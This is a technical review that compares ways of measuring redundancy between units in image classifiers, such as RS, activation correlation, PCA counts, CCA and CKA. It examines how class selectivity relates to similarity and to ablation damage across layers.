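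Safaai and colleagues did not compute RS, but it also compares raw activation sizes. In such networks, it therefore makes more sense to measure RS after batch normalization. Batch normalization still doesn't completely fix these sizes, because doubling its learned scale and shift doubles the ReLU's output.

The scales of units in a trained network are not arbitrary, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages making a unit's incoming weights huge and its outgoing weights tiny. But there is no reason to expect all units to share a common scale, and Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, found that average activations vary considerably within a network. These differences in scale probably explain some of the variation in RS. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation over real images would remove the dependence on scale. RS would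 then require real images, but still no labels.

### Copying a unit

If we add an exact copy of the target to the eight-unit layer and split the target's outgoing weights between the two, the function is again unchanged, and the target has a perfect substitute. But the copy's activation equals the target's on every image and never exceeds it, so RS doesn't count the copy. RS falls slightly, to 2/9, or 0.22. If no other unit had exceeded the target, RS would be 0 despite the duplicate.

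The independent version does not help. If $a$ is the target's activation and $S$ is the sum over the seven original competitors, adding the copy changes the objective to

$$a - \frac{a + S}{8} = \frac{7}{8}\left(a - \frac{S}{7}\right)$$

This is the old objective multiplied by 7/8, so the same image maximizes it.

RS also treats near-copies asymmetrically. If the copy's output is 1 percent larger than the target's, the copy counts as a substitute for the target, and the target's RS rises to 3/9. The target does not count as a substitute for the copy, whose RS is 2/9. Including ties in the formula would handle exact copies, but it would still exclude a copy whose output is 1 percent smaller.

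Chen and colleagues say an RS of 1 means that all units have the same representation as the target. Their formula gives the opposite result, because every unit in a layer of identical units has an RS of 0. RS can never quite reach 1, because a unit cannot exceed itself.

Rescaling and copying units cover much of what can vary between networks that compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing one of these steps.

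### Correlation over real images

A more common approach is to correlate the activations of two units over a set of real images. For units $i$ and $j$ with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, Li and colleagues compute

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i - \mu_i)(a_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

The study used AlexNet-style networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each position in a feature map counts as a separate observation, which avoids reducing the map to one number. In the first layer, where maps are 55 by 55, this gives about 151 million observations per unit.

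Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a unit's output by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, and an exact copy scores 1. In these respects, correlation handles both cases where RS fails. It does depend on the choice of images, and because it compares the same position in both maps, it can be low for two filters that detect the same fine edge a pixel apart.

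Correlation captures only linear relationships between two units. To see whether that matters, Li and colleagues matched units across separately trained networks, first by correlation and then by mutual information. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures, so correlation seems to miss little.

Correlation is measured between two units, so scoring one unit means summarizing its correlations with all the others, and the score depends on the summary chosen. The highest correlation identifies the unit's closest match, but the highest of hundreds of noisy values tends to be too high. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), which compares separate networks, deals with this by choosing each unit's match on one set of data and measuring the correlation on another.

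Dravid and colleagues use a stricter rule to find neurons that recur across models, matching two neurons only if each is the other's most highly correlated counterpart. Untrained networks gave few matches, so the rule does not simply produce pairs by chance. In trained models, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the neurons multiplies the matches by only about 1.4 to 1.6. A match suggests that both models learned the same feature, but it does not show that either model has a spare copy of it.

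Safaai and colleagues instead average over all the other units in the layer, after converting each correlation $\rho_{ij}$ into an estimate of shared information:

$$\bar{R}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - \rho_{ij}^2\right)$$

The conversion gives extra weight to strong correlations. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.14, while one of 0.99 contributes 1.96. Even so, a unit's average can be low when it has a near-perfect substitute. In a layer of 64 units, a unit with one partner at 0.99 and no correlation with the rest scores about 0.031, slightly less than the 0.032 or so for a unit that has a correlation of 0.25 with all 63 others and no close substitute among them.

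### Combinations of units

Several units together may reproduce another unit's activation even if none of them is similar to it individually. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of the activations of 16 other units, which are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is only 0.25, but the 16 units together determine its activation exactly.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) defines a unit as linearly redundant if its activations are a linear combination of those of other units in the same layer. The layer's activations form a matrix with one row per unit and one column per observation. The rank of this matrix is the size of the largest set of units in which none is a linear combination of the others, and the remaining units are redundant. Like correlation, the rank does not change when a unit is rescaled. Each exact copy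 of a unit adds one redundant unit.

In real networks, almost no unit is an exact combination of others, because of small irregularities. Casper and colleagues therefore use principal component analysis, which replaces the units with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much of the layer's variance each explains. They count the components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. If 40 components are enough for a layer of 64 units, 24 units are redundant. They found similar trends with thresholds as low as 85 percent.

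The threshold brings back some dependence on scale. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 96 and 4. One component explains 96 percent of the total, so the layer has one redundant unit. Multiplying the weaker unit's output by 5 raises its variance to 100, so the layer then has no redundant units. Scaling every unit to the same variance before the analysis would avoid this.

The method also counts redundant units without identifying them. If unit C is the sum of units A and B, one of the three is redundant, but it could be any of them, because A is also C minus B. Casper and colleagues show with a constructed example that removing a redundant unit can still do harm.

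Safaai and colleagues adapt the idea to individual units by using linear regression to predict a unit's activation from the other units in its layer. They then look for the smallest group, of at most ten units, that explains at least 95 percent as much variance as all the candidate units together. In the layers nearest the input, a single other unit was enough for 28 to 48 percent of units. In the deepest convolutional layers, 67 to 78 percent of units reached the limit of ten. Comparing units two at a time might therefore work reasonably well in early layers but miss most of the overlap in late ones.

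Safaai and colleagues describe the units that need only one other unit as having a near-duplicate, but a unit can meet their criterion without having one. If the whole layer can explain only 40 percent of a unit's variance, one other unit that explains 38 percent is enough.

### Weights, on-off patterns and concepts

One can also compare units without running images through the network. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how neurons in a layer tend to form groups with similar outputs during training. It measures their similarity by the cosine between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Two ReLU neurons with a cosine of 1 can act as a single neuron if the vectors include the bias.

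A low cosine is harder to interpret. If two units take their input from different channels that are copies of each other, their weight vectors can have a cosine of 0 while their outputs are identical.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares ReLU neurons by their activation signatures, meaning which images in a sample activate each neuron. It groups neurons with identical signatures and sets aside those that are always or never active, since their signatures don't distinguish between images. Rescaling a neuron leaves its signature unchanged, but the signature doesn't record how strongly the neuron responds to each image. Activations of 1, 0 and 5 on three images give the same signature as 4, 0 and 2, although the correlation between them is only 0.19.

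*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares what units appear to represent by assigning each unit a vector for its concept and measuring the cosine between these vectors. Units from different layers or models can be compared this way. To score a group of units for redundancy, it takes each unit's highest similarity to any other and averages the results. The paper warns that similar concepts can have different functions. Zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are semantically close, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need separate units for them.

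### Measures that compare whole layers

Much of the literature on representational similarity compares whole layers, either within one network or across two. The best-known methods, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), do not score individual units.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the same images. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations of all the pairs are often averaged to give a single score. Because the weights can take any values, reversible linear mixing of a layer's units doesn't change the result.

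CKA starts from pairs of images instead. For each layer, it builds a table $K$ of how similar the layer's responses are to every pair of images $\mu$ and $\nu$. Each entry is the product of the two activations, summed over all units, after subtracting each unit's mean. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine between this table and the corresponding table $L$ for the other layer:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{\mu,\nu} K_{\mu\nu} L_{\mu\nu}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\mu,\nu} K_{\mu\nu}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\mu,\nu} L_{\mu\nu}^2}}$$

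Because each entry sums over units, different sets of units can produce the same table. For example, replacing two activations $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ changes both units but leaves every entry the same. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) discusses three other methods that produce one score for a pair of representations. One of them, soft matching, pairs individual units but then averages over the pairs.

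The table below gives the effect of rescaling or copying a unit on each measure, with the function of the network held fixed.

| Measure | What receives a score | Doubling one unit's output | Adding an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | A unit | Can fall to 0 | Falls slightly or stays at 0 |
| Activation correlation | A pair of units | No effect | The copy scores 1 |
| Linear redundancy (exact) | A layer | No effect | One more redundant unit |
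| Linear redundancy (95 percent of variance) | A layer | Can change | Usually one more redundant unit |
| Cosine of weights | A pair of units | No effect | The copy scores 1 |
| Activation signature | A pair of units | No effect | The copy matches |
| CCA | A pair of layers | No effect | No effect |
| CKA | A pair of layers | Can change | Can change |

Measures based on tables of image similarities can change greatly even when the network's function stays the same. Theiss and colleagues calculated the correlation between the entries of a hidden layer's table and those of a fixed reference table. They proved that changes to a ReLU network with one hidden layer can bring this correlation as close as desired to either 1 or −1 while preserving the network's function. The result holds if the network is wide enough and there are not too many test images relative to the number of pixels. For 100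 images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

Training may rule out most of these extreme cases. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, all versions of a network that have the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same table. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, though training may not reach that minimum.

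## How the correlation between the two measures changes from layer to layer

Chen and colleagues computed RS and the class selectivity index for the units of four image classifiers. In a small convolutional network, more selective units tended to have higher RS, but this tendency was weaker in deeper layers. The other three networks showed only part of this pattern or none of it.

### Results in four networks

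The small network has four convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128 and 128 units, all with 3-by-3 filters. Chen and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), then plotted RS against class selectivity for every unit in the first and third layers. In both layers, more selective units had higher RS. With plain activation maximization, most units were at the low end of both scales and only a few were at the high end. The independent version showed the same trend.

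They then calculated a Spearman correlation for each of the four layers. The correlations were positive and fell gradually with depth. The size of the drop is hard to judge because the coefficients appear only as points on a graph without error bars.

In the fully connected layer just before the classifier, selectivity was high and RS was mostly zero. Chen and colleagues say that each unit in this layer has to represent a single class for the network to perform well. They don't give the layer's size, but this would fit a layer with one neuron for each of the ten classes. If that is its size, neither result is surprising, because training directly rewards these neurons for being class-selective, and an image that maximizes the dog score will seldom produce a higher score for another class.

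For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues plotted layers 1, 3, 9 and 11. Unselective units again had low RS in the shallow layers. In the deep layers, RS was small for all units and hardly varied. The change apparently starts at a specific layer, but they don't say which. They report no correlations for this network.

In an MLP with layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 neurons, also trained on CIFAR-10, most neurons in every layer had nearly the same RS. There are no correlations for this network either.

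The last network was a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet. Many of its units had low selectivity and low RS, but the correlation between the two varied irregularly across the 13 convolutional layers. Chen and colleagues report no correlation in the main text, but in a figure caption they describe the measures as related in some layers. Both descriptions could be fair, given how scattered the 13 coefficients are. Even if the true correlation were zero in every layer, 13 independent tests would have a 49 percent chance of producing at least one result significant at the usual 5 percent level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the VGG16 result differs from their others and leave it to future work.

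The paper doesn't report repeated training runs for any of the networks, so each result may come from a single trained network. The same text appeared online in 2018 and again in 2019, so the two postings count as one study. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication.

### Extracting and integrating features

Chen and colleagues attribute the falling correlation to the different functions of early and later layers. The first few layers extract features, and a selective unit there responds to a simple pattern that other units also respond to, so its RS is high. Later layers integrate these features into the information needed for classification, and a unit's class selectivity is no longer closely related to how distinctive its feature is. In VGG16, they place the boundary between the two functions at the point where RS becomes uniformly small. They also conclude that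 the MLP only integrates features and performs poorly because it has no layer to extract them.

One problem with this explanation is that the study's only evidence of a layer's function is RS. The MLP result, for example, shows that RS hardly varies, and any conclusion about what the layers do is interpretation. A more familiar explanation for MLPs' poor performance on images is that they can't apply the same filter at every position, so they have to learn a pattern separately for each place it may occur.

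The ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The ImageNet network has the same convolutional design as the one trained on CIFAR-10, and presumably also has to extract features before combining them. If this division of labour caused the falling correlation, the correlation should have fallen in the ImageNet network too.

Some evidence also suggests that the deep layers of VGG16 are largely unnecessary for CIFAR-10. Garg, Panda and Roy (2018), in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, counted the principal components needed to explain 99.9 percent of the variance in each layer of a VGG16 with batch normalization. The number grew up to layer 7 and shrank from layer 8 onwards. They then removed layers from the end, one at a time, and retrained the network after each removal. Accuracy began to fall only when fewer than seven layers were left. The uniformly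 small RS in layers 9 and 11 might therefore be typical of surplus layers rather than of layers that integrate features. This doesn't refute the division of labour, since a shorter network could learn to integrate features in earlier layers.

### Ties, noise and small layers

A rank correlation can fall because two quantities have become unrelated, but also because one of them has stopped varying. RS is prone to this because it is a count divided by the number of units, so many units can have exactly the same value. Suppose three layers have eight units each, with the same eight selectivity scores but different RS values:

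| Selectivity | RS in layer A | RS in layer B | RS in layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **Spearman correlation** | **1** | **0.76** | **0.58** |

A more selective unit never has a lower RS than a less selective one in any of these layers, yet the correlation falls from 1 to 0.58. The usual calculation gives tied units the average of the ranks they share, so the six units in layer B with an RS of zero all have rank 3.5. It then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. In layer C, the result depends on the one unit with a nonzero RS. The most selective unit has the RS of 0.125, and if the least selective unit had it instead, the correlation would be −0.58. If all eight RS values were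 zero, the correlation would be undefined.

In a large layer where a share $p$ of the units has an RS of zero and no two units have the same selectivity, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{1 - p^3}$$

Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, prove a limit of $1 - p^3$ for a version of the coefficient that doesn't adjust for the smaller spread of tied ranks. The usual version does adjust for it, so its limit is $\sqrt{1 - p^3}$. This limit is 0.94 with half the units at zero, 0.52 with 90 percent at zero and 0.17 with 99 percent, so ties lower it a lot only when most of the layer is tied. A low coefficient can then be misleading. In a simulation in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), where more than 80 percent of the values of both variables were zero, a correlation of 0.35 was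 close to the maximum of 0.40.

Ties are therefore a serious concern for the fully connected layer of the small network, and probably for the deep layers of the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. They seem less likely to explain the whole decline across the small network's convolutional layers, because RS still varied enough in the third layer to show a clear trend. The number of tied units in each layer would settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

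Noise also weakens correlations, especially where RS varies little, because the ranking depends on tiny differences that another random starting image might reverse. If the RS values from two starting images had a correlation of only 0.25, a true correlation of 0.6 between RS and selectivity would be measured as about 0.3, according to the standard formula for measurement error.

Judging substitutes by a single image may be unreliable. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) compares five candidate substitutes for each of a set of transformer components on 32 inputs. The candidate that was most often the best substitute was best on only 31 percent of the inputs, close to the roughly 30 percent expected if the best candidate were random for each input. Transformers are built very differently from convolutional networks, so this result is only a reason to repeat the RS measurement with several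 images per unit.

The layers of the small network also have few units, so their correlations are imprecise. The standard error of a Spearman correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ when the true correlation is near zero, or about 0.13 for 64 units and 0.09 for 128, and it is smaller when the correlation is strong. The difference between a 64-unit layer and a 128-unit layer has a standard error of about 0.15, so their coefficients would have to differ by roughly 0.3 to be clearly different. Descending order across the four layers is weak evidence for a trend, because the estimates would fall in that order about once in 24 times even if the true correlation were the same in every layer.

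Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they are calculated as if units were independent, but all the units in a network are trained together. A second network trained from a different random start might have noticeably different correlations, and the only way to measure how much they vary is to train the network several times.

### Patch size and scale

RS may also fall with depth because deeper units respond to a larger part of the image. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer has only 27 inputs at each position, so at most 27 of the small network's 64 first-layer filters can be linearly independent. Leaving aside the biases, at least 37 of the weighted sums are exact linear combinations of the others, so the first layer must contain a lot of overlap whatever the network learns. In the second layer, each filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs, so all 64 filters can be independent.

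The size of the patch also affects how well activation maximization singles out one unit. As a rough model, suppose that units compute weighted sums of $d$ pixel values and that their weights point in random directions. On the image that maximizes the target, another unit typically reaches only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of what it would reach on its own best image. To respond more strongly than the target, it would need weights about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. That is about 5 times as large for a patch of 27 pixel values and about 55 times for a whole CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

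By the ninth layer of VGG16, every unit covers the whole CIFAR-10 image, and the neurons of an MLP do so from the first layer. The model predicts a low and nearly constant RS in both cases, which fits the lack of variation Chen and colleagues found. Real units are not random, and beyond the first layer they don't compute weighted sums of pixels, so this is only a plausible mechanism. An untrained network would be a good test. If its RS also became small and uniform with depth, the decline would have little to do with what the layers had learned. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison.

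The positive correlation in early layers could have a similarly simple cause. RS compares raw activations, so units with small outputs tend to have high RS. If selective units have smaller outputs, the two measures will correlate whether or not the units resemble each other.

Morcos and colleagues compared each filter's class selectivity with the sum of its absolute weights. In their CIFAR-10 network, selective units tended to have smaller weights, while in their ImageNet network there was no correlation. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between datasets for RS. The match may be a coincidence, since the networks were different, and in a layer with batch normalization the size of a filter's weights doesn't affect its output.

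Lowering a unit's bias can raise both measures at once. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 6 for its top class and 4 for the other classes has a selectivity index of 0.2. Suppose its activation on its preferred image is 9. If its bias drops by 3 and it stays active on all these images, the means become 3 and 1, the index rises to 0.5, and the activation on the preferred image falls to 6. Any other unit with an activation between 6 and 9 on that image now counts towards the first unit's RS. The first unit has become more selective and appears easier to replace, although it still detects the same pattern.

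Subtracting each unit's mean over real images, as well as dividing by its standard deviation, would remove both effects from RS. If the correlation in the early layers remained, it would be much better evidence that selective units share their features with others.

### Evidence from other measures

Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning*, also studied VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but measured similarity by the cosine between filters' weights. They merged groups of filters as long as the average cosine between the groups was above 0.54. Two random filters with 4,608 weights, the number typical of the deep layers, would almost never have a cosine close to 0.54, although filters with that cosine are not near-copies.

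The first layer's 64 filters formed 32 groups. In layers 2 to 7, at least nine out of ten filters stayed separate. From layer 8 on, the groups were much larger, and in layer 11 the 512 filters formed 59 groups. After Ayinde and Zurada kept one filter from each group and retrained the network, its test error was 6.33 percent, compared with 6.20 percent before. The deep layers contain the most similar units by this measure, whereas their small RS would suggest that each unit there is distinctive.

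Garg and colleagues' counts of principal components also suggest more overlap in the deep layers. RS may give a different result because it doesn't count exact copies and can miss near-copies. However, the studies trained their networks separately, so it would be worth computing all three measures on the same network.

How similarity changes with depth also depends on the architecture. In ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which Ayinde and Zurada also trained on CIFAR-10, the filters nearest the input overlapped most and those in the last stage overlapped least, the reverse of the pattern in VGG16.

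The nearest comparison for VGG16 on ImageNet is in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018). For each unit, Sadeghi counted how many of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to each of the 1,000 classes, then correlated the counts of each pair of units to measure how similar their class preferences were. The average correlation over all pairs in a layer fell with depth, while the share of units that responded mainly to one class rose.

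Selectivity and similarity therefore moved in opposite directions from layer to layer. This is compatible with a positive correlation within a layer, because Sadeghi compared layer averages and Chen and colleagues compared units within a layer. The two similarity measures also differ. Under Sadeghi's measure, which uses labels and real images, two units are alike if they prefer the same classes, even if they respond to different features of those classes.

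A few near-perfect matches barely raise an average over hundreds of units, so a falling average does not mean that deep units have fewer close substitutes.

The best independent support for the early-layer result comes from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They added a term to the loss that made units more or less class-selective during training, then counted the principal components needed to explain 95 percent of each layer's variance. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, more selective networks needed fewer components in the layers up to the ninth. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they needed fewer in every layer. Each setting was trained 20 times, so these results are much less likely to be accidents of a single network. However, the comparison is between whole networks, some of them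 unusually selective or unselective, so it doesn't show that the more selective units within a layer are the ones that overlap.

Having few classes in the dataset may contribute to this link. If each unit in a layer responded equally to all images of one CIFAR-10 class and to no other images, nine components would explain all the variance, however many units the layer had. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a layer of VGG16 has at most 512 units, so each unit could respond to a different class. This might partly explain why Chen and colleagues found a correlation on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. It can't explain why the correlation declines with depth, because units should respond to the same classes as each other most often in the deep layers, where they are most selective.

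In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) looked for counterparts in a different network instead of the same layer. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured how much a linear function of one network's next-to-last layer could explain of the variance in the other's. Across five architectures on CIFAR-10, the average was between 63 and 88 percent. They repeated this with only the most selective 10 percent of neurons from each network, the most selective 20 percent, and so on. Smaller, more selective subsets explained less of the variance.

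Dong and colleagues connect this with the finding that selective units are not especially important, but the size of the subsets could explain it just as well. Suppose each of 64 neurons in one network has one counterpart in the other and is unrelated to the rest. With all 64 neurons from each network, the explained variance is 100 percent. With six random neurons from each, a neuron's counterpart is included about one time in ten, so the explained variance drops to about 10 percent. Testing random subsets of the same sizes would separate the two explanations, but Dong and colleagues don't report such a test. They also define selectivity by kurtosis, which is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few images and weakly to most, whatever classes those images belong to.

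All of these comparisons use trained networks, and the two measures may be related differently earlier in training. In the ResNet-50 that Ranadive and colleagues trained on ImageNet, class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs in the earlier layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (Yu, Alesiani and colleagues, 2021) tracked how strongly the feature maps in each layer of a VGG16 depended on one another as it trained on CIFAR-10. This dependence increased in all layers, but later in the upper ones. If both trends occur in the same network, units in the early layers become less selective on average while their overlap increases. Measuring RS and selectivity every few epochs would show whether the early-layer correlation is there from the start or develops during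 training.

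## What happens when selective units are removed

Researchers ablate selective units to test whether a trained network depends on them, since a correlation between selectivity and similarity doesn't show this. The answer varies with the layer and with the kind of damage they measure.

### Overall performance

In the first systematic test, published in 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then compared each unit's class selectivity index with the rise in test loss. In the MNIST network the Spearman correlation was 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units barely changed the loss. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. In the ResNet-50,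 ablating highly selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

Squaring the rank correlations gives the share of the variation in importance ranks that selectivity accounts for, which is less than 1 percent in the MNIST network and about 18 percent in the CIFAR-10 network. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation runs in the opposite direction from what most people would expect. Mutual information was little better, predicting importance poorly in all three networks, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

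Morcos and colleagues even suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. They based this partly on experiments in which they removed growing numbers of units in random order. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they can only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, which lowers selectivity, also made networks more robust to ablation.

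This evidence is suggestive, but batch normalization changes many things about a network besides its selectivity. Ablating units in a trained network also can't show whether the network would have performed better if it had never developed selective units. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower conclusion that the class selectivity index is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance.

### Accuracy on single classes

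Zhou and colleagues replied later in 2018 that measuring only overall accuracy misses most of the damage. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, and measured accuracy separately for every class. In the AlexNet trained on Places, no single ablation in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Removing the bed unit had a typical effect, lowering accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels but only 0.2 points overall. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points on the waterfall class, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

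Among hundreds of classes, the worst-affected will show some loss by chance alone. Suppose that ablating a unit changes whether the network is correct on 5 percent of the images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 images per class, as in Places, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the largest loss among 365 classes would typically be nearly 5 points. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the largest loss would typically be about 10 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be explained this way, but a 10-point loss on a single ImageNet class might be due to chance.

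Zhou and colleagues controlled for this problem. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which replaces the units with an equal number of random mixtures of them. They then set one mixture to zero and reversed the rotation. Without the zeroing, the reversal would undo the rotation and leave accuracy unchanged. In both the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet-18, removing a random mixture reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did. Chance inflates the worst loss for mixtures and real units alike, so it can't explain the difference. Removing a real unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but that difference was tiny.

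Zhou and colleagues plot a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a loss of 23 points appears as −23, and the signs of their correlations are easy to misread. The positive correlation between selectivity and the overall drop means that removing a more selective unit does less damage to overall accuracy, in line with Morcos and colleagues. Selectivity also has a strongly negative correlation with the largest class drop, so removing a more selective unit does more damage to the class it affects most. The two groups therefore agree about overall accuracy but disagree about whether it is the right thing to measure.

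Selectivity also helps to predict which class is harmed most when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starts. On units from three of the copies, they fitted a simple classifier that predicts the most harmed class from the unit's selectivity for each class. On units from the other two copies, it was right 38 percent of the time. Guessing evenly among the 365 classes would be right 0.3 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't report that figure. Two other properties worked about as well: the correlation between a unit's activation and the network's predicted probability for each class, and the unit's overlap with labelled visual concepts. The three scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other, too close to rank with only about 500 test units.

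How much a class depends on single units varies with how the network is trained. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the largest drops in class accuracy caused by removing a single unit, in all of the convolutional layers. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced these drops much more in that layer, but increased them in the layer before. The network's accuracy was also 2 percent lower with dropout.

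### A few units for each class

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, adding at each step the unit whose removal reduced a chosen class's accuracy the most. Averaged over all classes, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect. This is strong evidence that each class depends on a small number of units, but weaker evidence about selectivity, because the procedure chose units by how much their removal reduced accuracy, not by how selective they were. If the same images were used to choose the units and to measure the drops in accuracy, the reported drops are also somewhat too large.

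Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided the second problem by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places. For each class they tested how well the network could tell it from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50 percent. The results for ski resorts were:

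| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (guessing scores 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its score to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

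The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. All four also occur elsewhere, so these units probably have much lower class selectivity than a dedicated ski resort detector would, even though they are vital to the class. Bau and colleagues also found that the units whose activity best matched a recognizable concept tended to be important to many classes, while units that mattered to only one class or none were harder to interpret. Class selectivity would miss much of this, because it is lower for units that respond to several classes.

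Later work supports the view that removing selective units does targeted damage. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet to tell images apart without class labels, then added a simple classifier. They identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, zeroed one of these sets at a time across all layers, and recorded the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each set served as a control for the others, because general damage would have affected the same classes whichever set was zeroed. The correlation between the damage from two different sets averaged 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21.

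*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that handles several kinds of input. It suppresses the top 10 percent of face-selective units in the part that processes images, and concludes that they are necessary for face perception in the model. Conversely, pushing 15 percent of the face-selective units towards "face" made the model report a face in nearly every image, whatever the image showed. This result is harder to interpret because forcing units to be active may create combinations of activity that no real image would produce.

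The evidence from the audio model in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* is more mixed. Zeroing 22 neurons that respond to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed the others only slightly, whereas zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. Zeroing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz, which the model had identified perfectly, mainly improved its recognition of country and pop. Zeroing random neurons made no difference here, so the selective ones clearly affect the output. The paper attributes the improvement to the model having relied too much on the selective neurons, which had led it to confuse other genres.

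### Selectivity and importance within a layer

In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, ablating units in early layers did more damage than ablating later ones. The same seems to be true of some language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ablates neurons that recur in separately trained copies of the model and finds that the first layer is the most sensitive.

Because selectivity also rises with depth, combining layers can even reverse a positive relationship, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the first layer has three units with selectivity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, whose removal lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points. The second layer has three units with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, whose removal lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units.

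Amjad and colleagues showed in 2018 that this happens in real networks. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts for each setting, and ranked the neurons by mutual information and by Kullback-Leibler selectivity. Then they removed growing groups of neurons from the top or the bottom of each ranking, since removing a single neuron often has too little effect to measure.

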